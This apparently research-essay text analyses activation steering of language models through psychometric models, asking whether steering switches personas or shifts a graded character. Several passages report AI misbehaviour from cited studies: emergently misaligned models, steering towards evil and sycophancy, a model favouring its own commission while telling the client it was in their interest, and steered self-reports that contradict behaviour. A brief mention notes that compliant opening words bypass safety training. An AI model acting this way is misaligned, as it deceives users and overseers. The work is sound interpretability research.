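The log-odds of "Yes" are therefore the difference between two logits. If steering changes both logits at a constant rate, their difference also changes at a constant rate, and the probability follows a sigmoid. When steering is weak, nearly any vector changes the logits at an almost constant rate, as in the approximation that Venkatesh and Kurapath used. We would therefore expect steering in general to produce a straight line in log-odds near zero. The results of Bigelow and colleagues are more informative because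 the line continues over a wide range and roughly the same slope works at every prompt length.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, each representing one concept, and the model learns one vector for each context, which it converts directly into logits. When they steer this model with a difference of means, the total probability of the target concept always rises with steering strength along a sigmoid curve, although the strength scale may need stretching. The proof doesn't involve personas, and the "concept" can be any set of words that tend to follow the same contexts.

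They then tested the prediction on eleven real models with twelve concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy as well as mathematics and coding. At each steering strength, they collected 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model labelled each reply as showing the concept or not. The curves were mostly sigmoid. Some departed from this shape at particular layers and strengths, where punctuation became the most probable next token and the replies degenerated. Steering a model towards mathematics presumably doesn't replace the Assistant with a mathematician, so a similar curve for evil is weak evidence that an evil persona has replaced the Assistant.

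The judge's yes-or-no labels also make these curves less informative about how strongly each reply shows the trait. Suppose joy in the replies increases evenly with steering strength, and the judge labels a reply "yes" once it passes a certain level of joy. Because replies vary a little at each strength, the share of "yes" labels would rise in an S shape rather than evenly.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues and also used a psychopathy dataset. They wrote two answers to each prompt, one that showed the trait and one that did not, and calculated the log-odds from the probabilities the model gave the two answers. The log-odds rose in a nearly straight line at low steering strengths, then bent and levelled off.

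To describe the whole curve, Xu and colleagues multiply the straight line by a factor that shrinks as steering takes the activation further from those the model normally produces:

log-odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

D(m) is close to 1 for weak steering and falls towards 0 for strong steering, while β reflects where the activation was before steering. For difference-of-means vectors on the psychopathy data, this formula accounted for 97% of the variation in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The close fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because the formula has nine adjustable constants: a, β, b, three in D for positive strengths and three more for negative ones. A formula with that many constants can follow almost any smooth curve.

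The two groups interpret the straight part of the line differently. Xu and colleagues describe an activation's position along the direction as the intensity of a preference, which suggests that the preference is a matter of degree. Bigelow and colleagues describe it as the model's belief in one persona over its complement. They agree about the measurements, so we need other grounds for choosing between their descriptions.

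### One character that changes by degrees

Psychologists have long used a similar formula for graded traits. Item response theory describes how a person's answers to test questions depend on a hidden trait, usually written θ (theta). In one common version, the probability that someone says "yes" to a statement is

p = σ(s(θ − t))

The threshold t is the level of the trait at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and s determines how sharply the probability of "yes" changes around that level. Someone with moderate psychopathy might accept a statement about putting their own interests first but reject one about ruining a rival, because the second has a higher threshold.

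Now suppose that a language model has a single character whose psychopathy is θ, and that steering raises θ evenly from its starting level, so that θ = θ₀ + k·m. Substituting this into the formula gives

log-odds = s(θ₀ + k·m − t) = (s·k)m + s(θ₀ − t)

This is a·m + b again, with a = s·k and b = s(θ₀ − t). If we also let examples in the prompt raise θ by (γ/s)N^(1−α), the graded character reproduces the whole model of Bigelow and colleagues, including the crossover points, and would have had the same correlation of 0.98.

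A single character can produce the same probabilities as the invented example. Let θ equal the steering strength m, and choose a statement with t = 2 and s = 1.5. The log-odds of "yes" are then 1.5(m − 2), or −3 + 1.5m, so the probabilities at strengths 0 to 4 are the same as the flatterer's in the table. At a strength of 2, the character is halfway along the scale and has even odds of accepting the statement, whose threshold is also 2.

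A model that gradually became more sycophantic could also produce the same average curve as the two personas. Its typical reply would score 9, 20.5, 47.5, 74.5 and 86 at these strengths, and only the spread of scores among individual replies would differ.

Separate curves for each question could help distinguish the two accounts. If the character is graded, the model should accept a mild statement with t = 1 half the time at a steering strength of 1, and a harsh one with t = 3 half the time at a strength of 3. If the model switches between two fixed personas, both questions should be halfway between their lowest and highest acceptance rates at the same strength. Suppose the ordinary persona accepts the mild statement 20% of the time and the harsh one never, while the psychopath accepts them 100% and 60% of the time. When each persona has a probability of 50%, the model accepts the mild statement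 60% of the time and the harsh one 30%, and both rates are at their midpoints.

The persona-switching reading could still allow for different midpoints, because the wording of a question can make one persona more likely. Each question could then have its own value of b and reach its midpoint at its own steering strength. But supporters would have to explain why the midpoints come in order of harshness, which the graded account predicts without any further assumption.

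Bigelow and colleagues could not detect such differences between questions because they fitted averages over randomly chosen ones, and they say their model fits averages better than the raw data. Averaging over questions hides jumps, and it can also flatten the slope. For example, two questions might both have a = 1.5, but one has b = −6 and the other b = 0. Between strengths 0 and 4, the first goes from 0.2% to 50% and the second from 50% to 99.8%, while their average goes from 25% to 75%. A sigmoid through those two average points has a slope of about 0.55, so the model's answer to either question is almost three times as sensitive to steering as the average suggests.

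### The two concepts are an assumption

Bigelow and colleagues assumed two alternatives from the start, so their study could not have discovered that there are two personas. The alternatives are not quite a pair of personas either, because one is the target and the other covers everything else, from the ordinary Assistant to a confused or saintly character. Their general equation sums over all the concepts a model might have learned, and it allows those concepts to form a continuum. They narrowed it to two for the experiments and list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.

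The formula also fits very different kinds of concept. In one test, examples in the prompt mislabeled financial news according to a fixed rule, and the model had to learn the new labels. Such a rule seems either to apply or not. In another test, the traits included interests in science and music, which people have to varying degrees. The held-out correlation was 0.96 for the labels and 0.87 for the traits. The second correlation may be lower because the formula works less well for traits that come in degrees, or because the models already tended to express these interests without steering, which left less room for change.

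The averages can still be smooth with more than two personas. For example, we could add a moderate persona that always scores 47.5 to the frank persona and the flatterer, with log-odds of −0.5 + 0.75m against the frank persona.

| Steering strength | Frank (5) | Moderate (47.5) | Flatterer (90) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 23 |
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 9% | 34 |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 48 |
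| 3 | 9% | 51% | 40% | 61 |
| 4 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 72 |

As steering gets stronger, the moderate persona becomes more common, then less common as the flatterer overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most individual tokens follow this pattern, and they observed the same rise and fall in real models. Many intermediate replies at medium strength would therefore rule out switching between these two personas, but not switching among three.

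### Classes and continua in psychometrics

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether people with depression form a distinct group or are at one end of a scale. They can try to explain the same questionnaire answers with either a latent-class model, which assigns each person to one of a few hidden groups, or a latent-trait model, which places each person on a hidden continuum.

*Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistics, describes latent-class models as item response models with a discrete hidden variable. According to the review, researchers prefer classes when they want to sort people into groups and a continuum when they want to score them. The choice can therefore reflect the purpose of a test as much as the nature of the trait.

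The Rasch model is the simplest item response model, in which all questions have the same slope s. *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model* (2012) points out that the theory behind the model does not require the trait to have a continuous distribution. The questions can follow logistic curves even if the people taking the test occupy only three or four separate levels of θ. Finding a logistic curve therefore doesn't show whether anyone is at the levels in between.

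Mathematicians have also shown how well classes can imitate a continuum. A latent-class version of the Rasch model nearly always fits the distribution of total scores perfectly if it has at least about half as many classes as the test has questions, so six classes are enough for a ten-question test. With that many classes, it also gives the same estimates of each question's difficulty as a standard method that makes no assumption about how the trait is distributed.

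Two classes can sometimes be enough too. In *Continuous and Discrete Latent Structure Models for Item Response Data*, Haertel (1990) derived the conditions under which a two-class model agrees with a continuous-trait model. The continuous model uses the normal ogive, an S-shaped curve very close to the sigmoid. Haertel also showed how to convert each model's constants into the other's, extended the results to several traits and more than two classes, and illustrated them with answers to the Law School Admission Test.

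This agreement holds only under particular conditions and can fail with more detailed data. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* compares a continuous model with a class model for numerical scores instead of yes/no answers. Both can account for the covariances, which measure how much scores on different questions rise and fall together. But when statisticians fit the models to the complete pattern of scores, the results generally differ. If the data come from one normally distributed trait, a two-class model underestimates the covariances, an error that researchers can detect.

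Comparing models is therefore more useful than showing that one of them fits. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* demonstrates this with two questionnaires, one about extraversion and one made up of meaningless items. The meaningless items appeared to measure some continuous trait very well. But latent class models fitted them better than the continuous model did, while the continuous model fitted the extraversion questionnaire better. If the researchers had tested only the continuous model, they might have concluded that the meaningless questionnaire measured a real trait. Bigelow and colleagues tested only one kind of explanation, so its good fit doesn't show whether the rival would fit better.

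A language model could also have two separate personas that each vary by degrees. The short note *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* explains that people in the same class can likewise be at different points on a shared continuum. The regions that Beckmann and Butlin propose would be personas of this kind.

All these comparisons need each person's answers to several questions. A single yes/no question yields only the share of people who said "yes", and either kind of model can produce any share. Simulations suggest that with enough questions, researchers can usually compare how well the models fit and tell whether people differ by class, by degree or both. If they fit only class models to a continuous trait, they tend to find too many classes.

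For a language model, the closest equivalent of one person's answers is a set of answers from one conversation. Suppose a researcher asks two questions in each conversation, at a steering strength where each question has a 50% chance of a "yes". If the model switches between a persona that says "yes" to both questions and one that says "no" to both, half of the conversations will contain two "yes" answers and the other half two "no" answers. If a single character answers each question independently, only a quarter will contain two "yes" answers and a quarter two "no" answers, while half will contain one of each.

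Real conversations would be harder to interpret, because the first answer stays in the text and acts as an example for the second. With γ = 1, a first "yes" would raise the log-odds of another "yes" from 0 to 1, and its probability from 50% to 73%, whether the model has fixed personas or a graded character. If a first "no" has an equal and opposite effect, the two answers would differ in 27% of conversations. A researcher would therefore have to measure the effect of one example separately, by writing the first answer into the prompt. They would then have to check whether a graded character influenced that much by its own earlier answer could explain how often the two answers agree.

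## What can individual responses show that averages hide?

Persona switching and a graded change in character can produce the same average sycophancy score but different individual scores. Suppose steering raises a model's average to 47.5, halfway between a frank persona that always scores 5 and a flattering one that always scores 90. If the model is switching between these personas, using each for half of its replies, no reply will score near 47.5. If its character has shifted halfway, most replies will score near 47.5.

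The standard deviations would also be very different. With the two personas, every score is exactly 42.5 points from the average, so the standard deviation is 42.5. Replies spread evenly between 40 and 55 have a standard deviation of about 4.

Switching also predicts how the spread should change as steering gets stronger. If the flatterer writes a share p of the replies, the standard deviation is

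85 × √(p(1 − p))

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the spread is 18, 33, 42.5, 33 and 18 at strengths 0 to 4. A graded character's replies might also vary more in the middle of the scale, where scores have room to move both ways, but there is no reason to expect a spread close to 42.5.

Researchers would still need to plot the scores, because different distributions can have the same standard deviation. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, and so do scores in two equal clusters at 21 and 79. Researchers would also need many replies. If 1% of replies to a prompt are intermediate, they would need about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

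### Published scores for single steered replies

No published study seems to plot the trait scores of individual replies under steering. Papers usually report the average score at each steering strength, and sometimes a standard deviation. One standard deviation, for gpt-oss-20b steered towards evil, was close to the maximum possible, but it was calculated across replies to different questions.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, tried to produce intermediate levels of a trait on request. They trained a small network that takes each activation and a description of the trait as input and calculates how to shift the activation, rather than adding a fixed vector. They measured the average trait score at a series of steering strengths on ten questions, then used the curve to choose strengths for target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. They tested these strengths on ten new questions,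 with ten replies to each.

For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the averages were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, with coherence of about 90 throughout. Across seven traits and three models, the averages missed their targets by about 5 or 6 points, counting only the targets the method could reach (14 to 22 out of 28, depending on the model). So steering can often produce intermediate averages without damaging the replies.

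Jin and colleagues note that individual answers can differ from the target, and they print a few examples with scores. When asked whether modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles, a further-trained version of the model gave replies that scored 0.0, 26.6, 78.4 and 84.0, one for each of the four targets. The reply that scored 26.6 praised the question and said that many people feel this way, but its opening did not say that the model agreed. This is a plausible example of mild sycophancy, and the model probably didn't copy it from its training examples, since the sycophantic ones all scored at least 50.

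The model can therefore write an intermediate reply. The score rose by 52 points between the second and third replies, while the average for all questions rose by only 29. The researchers chose these four replies for readability, so we can't tell from them how often the model writes intermediate replies or makes jumps this large.

### Emergently misaligned models

Researchers who study emergent misalignment often collect many replies to the same prompt but tend to report only how many count as misaligned. The usual rule, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it, counts a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, used this rule and found 54 misaligned replies among 918 coherent ones, or 5.9%. A rate of about 5.9% could come from alignment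 scores that form a single cluster centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 19, or from a model that scores 90 in 94% of its replies and 10 in the rest.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much alignment scores varied between replies. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which made them broadly misaligned, and GPT-4o rated their replies for alignment. Qwen3.5's 140 rated replies averaged 53.5, with a standard error of 3.3. A standard error is normally the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replies, so the standard deviation was about 3.3 × √140, or 39, compared with about 5 before the fine-tuning.

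A spread of 39 is larger than evenly distributed scores would give, so many replies must have been near the ends of the scale, for example half near 15 and half near 92. The same calculation gives 34 to 43 for the other three models if nearly all of their 240 replies received valid ratings. This looks more like two types of reply than one moderately misaligned type. But the replies answer eight prompts, and a model that was always malicious on four of them and always harmless on the others would have a similar spread. Another 100 of Qwen3.5's replies have no valid rating, which could also distort its result.

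Costa and Vicente also had the models answer questionnaires while playing 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times for each persona. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the share to 48%, so part of this change came from fine-tuning in general. On a Big Five personality questionnaire, however, training on insecure code raised the share of extreme ratings from 29.8% to 60.4%, while training on secure code lowered it slightly, to 27.1%.

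Costa and Vicente attribute this to "persona-model collapse", a decline in the model's ability to represent personas and tell them apart. On their account, the personas become cruder. If the model were instead switching between two personas, its answers to the same question should often jump from one end of the scale to the other. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's ratings differed by four points or more between repeats for only 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and statement, though this never happened before fine-tuning.

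The sampling method could explain why such jumps were rare. Costa and Vicente used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by ten. If the model's original probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40%, it then gives the first answer about 98% of the time. To look for switching, researchers should sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

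Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can provide a separate clue about which persona wrote the reply. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misaligned reasoning models sometimes mention another persona in this reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". Researchers could compare the scores of replies that follow such a mention with the scores of other replies. If the scores formed two clusters and nearly all the replies that followed a mention were in one of them, this would be stronger evidence of persona switching than the clusters alone.

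### Variation between prompts

Pooling replies to different prompts can create two clusters even if the model's reply to each prompt never varies. Suppose the model starts flattering the user at a low steering strength on half of the prompts and at a high strength on the other half. At a medium strength, it always flatters the user on the first half and never on the second.

| What happens at medium strength | Average for each prompt | Standard deviation within a prompt | Standard deviation of all replies |
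|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt has its own sharp threshold | 5 or 90 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Two personas alternate on every prompt | 47.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Replies are moderately sycophantic on every prompt | 47.5 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows have identical histograms, and you can tell them apart only by repeating each prompt. If the thresholds are spread out, the first row can also produce a smooth average curve.

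Steering effects vary greatly between prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how far steering moved a model's answer to each question in sets of multiple-choice questions. In many of these sets, steering moved the answers to almost half the questions in the wrong direction. A vector can therefore have a modest positive effect on average while often having the opposite of its intended effect on individual answers. For example, if 55% of answers rise by 20 points and 45% fall by 10, the average rises by 6.5 points.

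Tan and colleagues trace much of the variation to the format of the answers. Models lean towards a particular letter, or towards "Yes" or "No", and the effect of steering depends on whether the answer they favour shows the trait. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the behaviours that steered well in one of their two models also tended to steer well in the other, so the variation seems to depend more on the questions than on the model.

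Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, obtained similar results using seven types of prompt to extract vectors. Every type had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often negative. Steering worked better when the differences in activation between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two behaviours were well separated.

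To test for switching, researchers could find the steering strength at which a prompt's average score is halfway between its lowest and highest values, then collect several hundred replies to that prompt at that strength. They could repeat this for other prompts.

### Judges that move scores towards or away from the middle

The judge can also create clusters or hide them. If it rarely gives middle scores, moderately sycophantic replies will split into low and high groups. The opposite bias may be more common. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models compressed their ratings towards the centre of the scale, which would bring two real clusters closer together. Judges can also be biased towards particular scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes one that tended to give a 4.

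*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that most studies use the score the judge gives in its text. This can create false clusters. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 55% probability of scoring 20 and a 45% probability of scoring 80, and reverses these figures for a similar reply. The most probable scores are 20 and 80, so the replies look like different types. Averaging over the judge's probabilities avoids this but can turn its uncertainty into a middle score, so researchers should look at the full distribution for each reply.

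A clear definition of the middle score should help. For instance, the instructions in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) define 50 as a partial case of the behaviour. Researchers could also write mildly sycophantic replies and check that the judge gives them middle scores.

Some behaviours can be measured without a rating scale. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered a model while it played economic games and recorded its choices. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how much money to share, so the model could choose an intermediate amount. A histogram of those amounts at a medium steering strength would show whether the model usually gave a moderate share or alternated between a generous share and almost nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma would be less useful, because a player can only cooperate or defect.

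### When an early sentence decides the rest

Researchers could be misled even if they had a perfect judge score hundreds of replies to one prompt, because a language model has to continue whatever it has already written. A moderately sycophantic model might open its review of a poem with "What a lovely poem" half the time and "This needs some work" the other half. If it then writes the rest of each review to match its opening, the scores will form two clusters.

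A single token can change which answer a model is likely to give. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer a question. They then replaced each token in the answer with other likely tokens and had the model finish the answer many times from each one. For one question, the most common result was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it suddenly shifted to the wrong name, Mia Sara. They found such turning points in many answers across seven tasks, sometimes at a punctuation mark or a space.

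The turning point in a response can come very early. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites research in which models committed to an answer at the first token, and other work in which starting the reply with a few compliant words was enough to bypass a model's safety training. The turning point can also come later, after apparent hesitation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a model acting as an investment adviser that wavered between the client's interests and its own commission. In one sentence of its reasoning, it settled on the option with the higher commission, then went on to justify it as good for the client.

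Before the first token, the model's activations are the same in every run with the same prompt and steering, apart from tiny numerical differences. Two clusters of responses therefore can't show that the model had selected a persona before it began to write. The clusters could come from a persona that emerged as the reply went on, as in Shanahan and colleagues' account, or from one moderate character that happened to start its replies in different ways.

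Researchers could test these explanations by starting every reply with the same words, such as "What a lovely poem". If the model then takes on a fixed flattering persona, the scores should be close to 90 at any steering strength. If its character is graded, the scores should still depend on the strength, and the average might rise from 60 at a strength of 1 to 85 at a strength of 3. The opening would have to be long enough to rule out the frank persona, which might also begin with a compliment.

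A single cluster of scores in the middle can also be misleading. If a model alternates between flattering and frank sentences, a judge may give the whole reply a score of 50, the same as a reply that is moderately flattering throughout. Scoring each sentence separately would distinguish the two.

### Steering along the Big Five

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, December 2025) examined steering in a setting where each choice is discrete. It used the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and explain its answers. This gave them five trait scores and a written description for every character.

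They then gave the model each description, asked it ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted the equation

s = w·a + b

where s is the trait score, a is the average activation and b is a constant. The weights w became the trait direction. This method draws on characters at many levels of a trait, whereas most trait directions come from only two contrasting sets.

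To test the extraversion direction, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that described it best. They steered at strengths between −0.4 and 0.4 because stronger steering produced gibberish. With their most reliable vector, the share of extraverted statements among the model's choices never fell as the strength increased, but it rose in unevenly spaced steps. Frising and Balcells explain the steps as threshold effects, in which the effect of steering builds up until the model chooses a different statement.

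This explanation is convincing because steps would appear even if the trait changed smoothly. With five choices, the share of extraverted statements can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Item response theory would also predict unequal steps, since each statement has its own threshold. Choosing "I am the life of the party" should require more extraversion than choosing "I feel comfortable around people". A switch between a fixed introvert and a fixed extravert would be more likely to change all five choices at once. The separate steps are therefore slight evidence for a graded trait, though they come from one task and one trait.

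When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect at any strength. This favours neither reading. If the description adds 8 to the log-odds of an extraverted choice and the strongest usable steering subtracts 3, the probability of that choice is still above 99%, whether the log-odds describe a choice between personas or a single character's level of extraversion.

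Steering also had little effect on free text. Frising and Balcells printed stories about a difficult decision, each generated at one of five steering strengths. The plot changed from a quarrel with a friend to a job in another city to a career in music, but the narrator did not become noticeably more or less outgoing. They did not score these stories, and they suggest that the effect may be subtle or that the context may override it.

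Other traits differ in how well results on multiple-choice questions carry over to free text. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the average sycophancy score in free text rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The average hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like general confusion than control of the trait. A regular curve on multiple-choice questions is therefore not enough to show that steering changes how a model behaves in conversation.

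### How psychologists test for types

Personality psychologists have developed taxometric methods to find out whether people fall into distinct types or differ by degree. These methods use patterns among several measures of the same trait, so they are more informative than a histogram of one score.

One of them, MAXCOV, uses covariance. Suppose the frank persona scores 5 and the flatterer 90 on two measures, agreement with false claims and praise of the user. Each persona's scores are constant, so the measures are unrelated within either persona. But if the flatterer writes a share p of the replies, the covariance of the two measures across all replies is

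p(1 − p) × 85 × 85

The covariance is 650 when p is 10% and 1,806 when p is 50%. A researcher sorts the replies by a third measure, divides them into groups and calculates the covariance in each group. If there are two types, the covariance should peak in the group with equal numbers of both, whereas on a continuum it should stay fairly level.

*Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* describes three related methods that recent studies usually combine. MAXEIG extends MAXCOV to more than two measures at a time. MAMBAC moves a cut-off along one measure and compares the average of another measure above and below it. A peak in the difference between those averages suggests a boundary between types. L-Mode combines all the measures into a single score and checks whether its distribution has two peaks.

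Real curves are rarely clear enough to judge by eye. Researchers therefore simulate data from two types and data from a continuum, matching both to features of the real data such as skewness. As *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* explains, they then calculate the comparison curve fit index:

CCFI = FitDim/(FitDim + FitCat)

FitDim is the distance between the real curve and the simulated curve for a continuum, and FitCat is its distance from the curve for types. If FitDim is 0.06 and FitCat is 0.02, the index is 0.75. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* treats values above 0.5 as favouring types and values below 0.5 as favouring a continuum, but considers values between 0.4 and 0.6 ambiguous.

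In *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential*, a study of people who play down abuse in their childhood, the L-Mode plot had several humps, but its comparison index was 0.31, which favours a continuum. So a histogram with two humps does not prove that there are two personas. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* found that some human traits close to malice, such as callousness and lack of concern for others, also appear to be continuous.

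Taxometric methods need several distinct measures and a large sample. The study of callousness combined questionnaire items into three or four separate measures, and *Probing the overarching continuum theory* had to leave out its replication sample, which was too small. Sample size is much less of a problem with language models, which can produce thousands of replies to the same prompt. A single sycophancy score would not be enough, but a judge could rate agreement, praise and failure to mention faults separately.

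The main difficulty is again that a model's earlier sentences influence its later ones. The measures may therefore be related even within a single character, and the method could falsely indicate two types. Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring each feature in a separate conversation, but then they could no longer tell which measurements belong to the same persona. They would also have to analyse each steering strength separately, because pooling replies from strengths of 0 and 4 could make any model that responds to steering appear to have two types.

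## Does steering change the character or only how strongly it shows?

If a steered model's replies to one prompt are all moderately sycophantic, the model is probably not switching between a frank persona and a flatterer. But steering may not have changed its character. The same frank editor can be blunt with a colleague and gentle with a nervous beginner, and steering might just move a model from one manner to the other. To test this expression reading, researchers have to look at what else changes when they steer.

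Suppose a researcher steers a chat model towards sycophancy and asks it to choose between two poems for a magazine. The model might gush over both but still pick the better one, still call itself an AI assistant, and still say that accuracy matters more than pleasing people. In that case only its manner would have changed, as the expression reading predicts. But if the model also accepted a bad price from a pushy seller, that would count against the expression reading, because its choices would have changed in a situation that has little to do with compliments.

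If a steered model makes different choices, this is evidence of a change in character only when the new choices fit the trait, because strong steering can damage a model and a damaged model may choose differently everywhere. The steering must also be strong enough to affect choices at all. Otherwise, finding no change in choices isn't evidence that the character stayed the same.

### The argument, premise by premise

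The case for the expression reading runs as follows:

1. A character has parts besides its manner, including what it takes itself to be, what it values and what it chooses.
2. Steering along a trait direction changes the model's manner.
3. The same steering leaves the other parts as they were.
4. Therefore, steering changes how strongly one character shows a trait and does not produce a different character.

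There is plenty of evidence that steering changes a model's manner, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also changes the model's identity, values and choices. The philosophical difficulty is in assuming that a character is separate from how it is expressed, because a character may consist only of dispositions to respond. If a model flatters every user on every topic, it is hard to say in what sense its character could still be frank.

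This objection has some force, but the expression reading is still meaningful. Someone who becomes blunt after two glasses of wine, but spends money and keeps promises as before, has changed in only a few dispositions. We can likewise ask how many of a model's dispositions change under steering, and how far the changes extend beyond its manner. The expression and graded-character readings then differ in degree.

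To keep the question testable, we have to ask about the model's character while someone is steering it. A defender could instead treat the added vector as a circumstance, like wine that a person has drunk, and argue that the model's character stayed the same because the model returns to normal without the vector. But by that argument, no vector could change a model's character, even one that made it malicious in everything it did.

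*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes traits such as neuroticism and sycophancy as dispositions that affect how a model speaks. This is close to the view that steering changes only how strongly a character shows, but sycophancy also affects what a model asserts.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes a model's self-description and its choices together. They steered four open models while the models answered two questionnaires and, separately, while they gambled. One questionnaire measured the Big Five traits and the other asked directly about willingness to take risks. In the gambling tasks, the model decided how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon for a reward it could lose.

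The researchers extracted steering directions from four kinds of source. The table gives the median effect for each kind, measured as the difference between adding the direction and subtracting it. Effects are in units of the standard deviation of that difference for random directions, and the researchers required an effect above about 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on gambling | Effect on questionnaires |
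|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own gambling choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the gambling task | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (Big Five) |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but not how they gambled. The researchers tested five such directions, including a persona vector for a "risk-seeking and bold" character. None clearly affected gambling in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task, but they affected questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations. This difference remained when the steering was stronger.

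Task instructions seemed to affect both, but an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also favours large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such surface features from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained.

They could also deliberately make a model's reported risk-taking diverge from its actual risk-taking. They combined a direction that affected gambling with one that affected self-description, then reversed the sign of the second. In 77% of cases the two moved in opposite directions, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

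These results support the claim that steering can leave a model's choices unchanged, but they don't fully fit the expression reading. Under that reading, the model's description of itself should also stay the same, but it changed most. The models also didn't seem to have a single underlying attitude to risk that steering could leave in place, since directions derived from a model's choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

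The study tested one trait in fairly small models and measured each choice from the probabilities of the possible answers, without letting the model write anything first. But prompting produces a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that prompts assigning an agreeable or self-controlled persona reliably changed how models rated themselves but had little measurable effect on sycophancy or risk-taking in tasks.

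### Decisions in games and grading

Steering towards altruism changed the model's decisions in *Persona Vectors in Games*. The researchers extracted the vector from Qwen2.5-7B's written answers to 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. In the Dictator Game, the model's average gift out of $100 rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The reasons it gave also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3.

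In another game, the model had caused the other player to lose money and could offer compensation. Steering at a strength of 5 tripled its altruism ratings but increased its offers by only 50%. This partly fits the view that steering changes only how strongly the character shows, because the model's language changed much more than its decisions.

In a game where the model could send money to a partner who had betrayed it, stronger steering along a forgiveness vector made its replies sound more forgiving but its decisions less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious $30 or so. The idea that steering changes only how strongly the character shows doesn't explain this well, because the decisions also changed, and in the opposite direction from the language.

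The altruism vector may have affected decisions because the dilemmas were about how much the model would give up for others. The model also justified its decisions in the games, so steering could have influenced them through the surrounding text. Steering had no such opportunity in Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling tasks.

Steering also changes how models grade schoolwork, a task further removed from the situations researchers use to extract trait directions. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models along seven trait directions and had them grade 4,500 short answers written by steered and unsteered models. Models steered towards "evil" or "impolite" gave lower grades, and those steered towards "good" or "optimistic" gave higher ones. The shifts were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in two Qwen models, but steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its average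 grade by 0.233.

General damage cannot easily explain this pattern, since steering towards evil and away from it moved grades in opposite directions. Damage better explains much of what happened when the same models wrote answers. In Qwen3-4B, steering in either direction along a trait often made the answers worse, and steering towards humour lowered their average grade by 0.42.

Harsher grading is some evidence that steering changes more than how strongly the character shows, because a grade is a decision about someone else's work. The effect depended on how much freedom the task allowed. Across the steered versions of Qwen3-4B, average grades varied by 0.338 for an essay on censorship and by only 0.021 for a question about cell membranes. But a vector could lower grades by making all the model's judgments more negative, without making it malicious.

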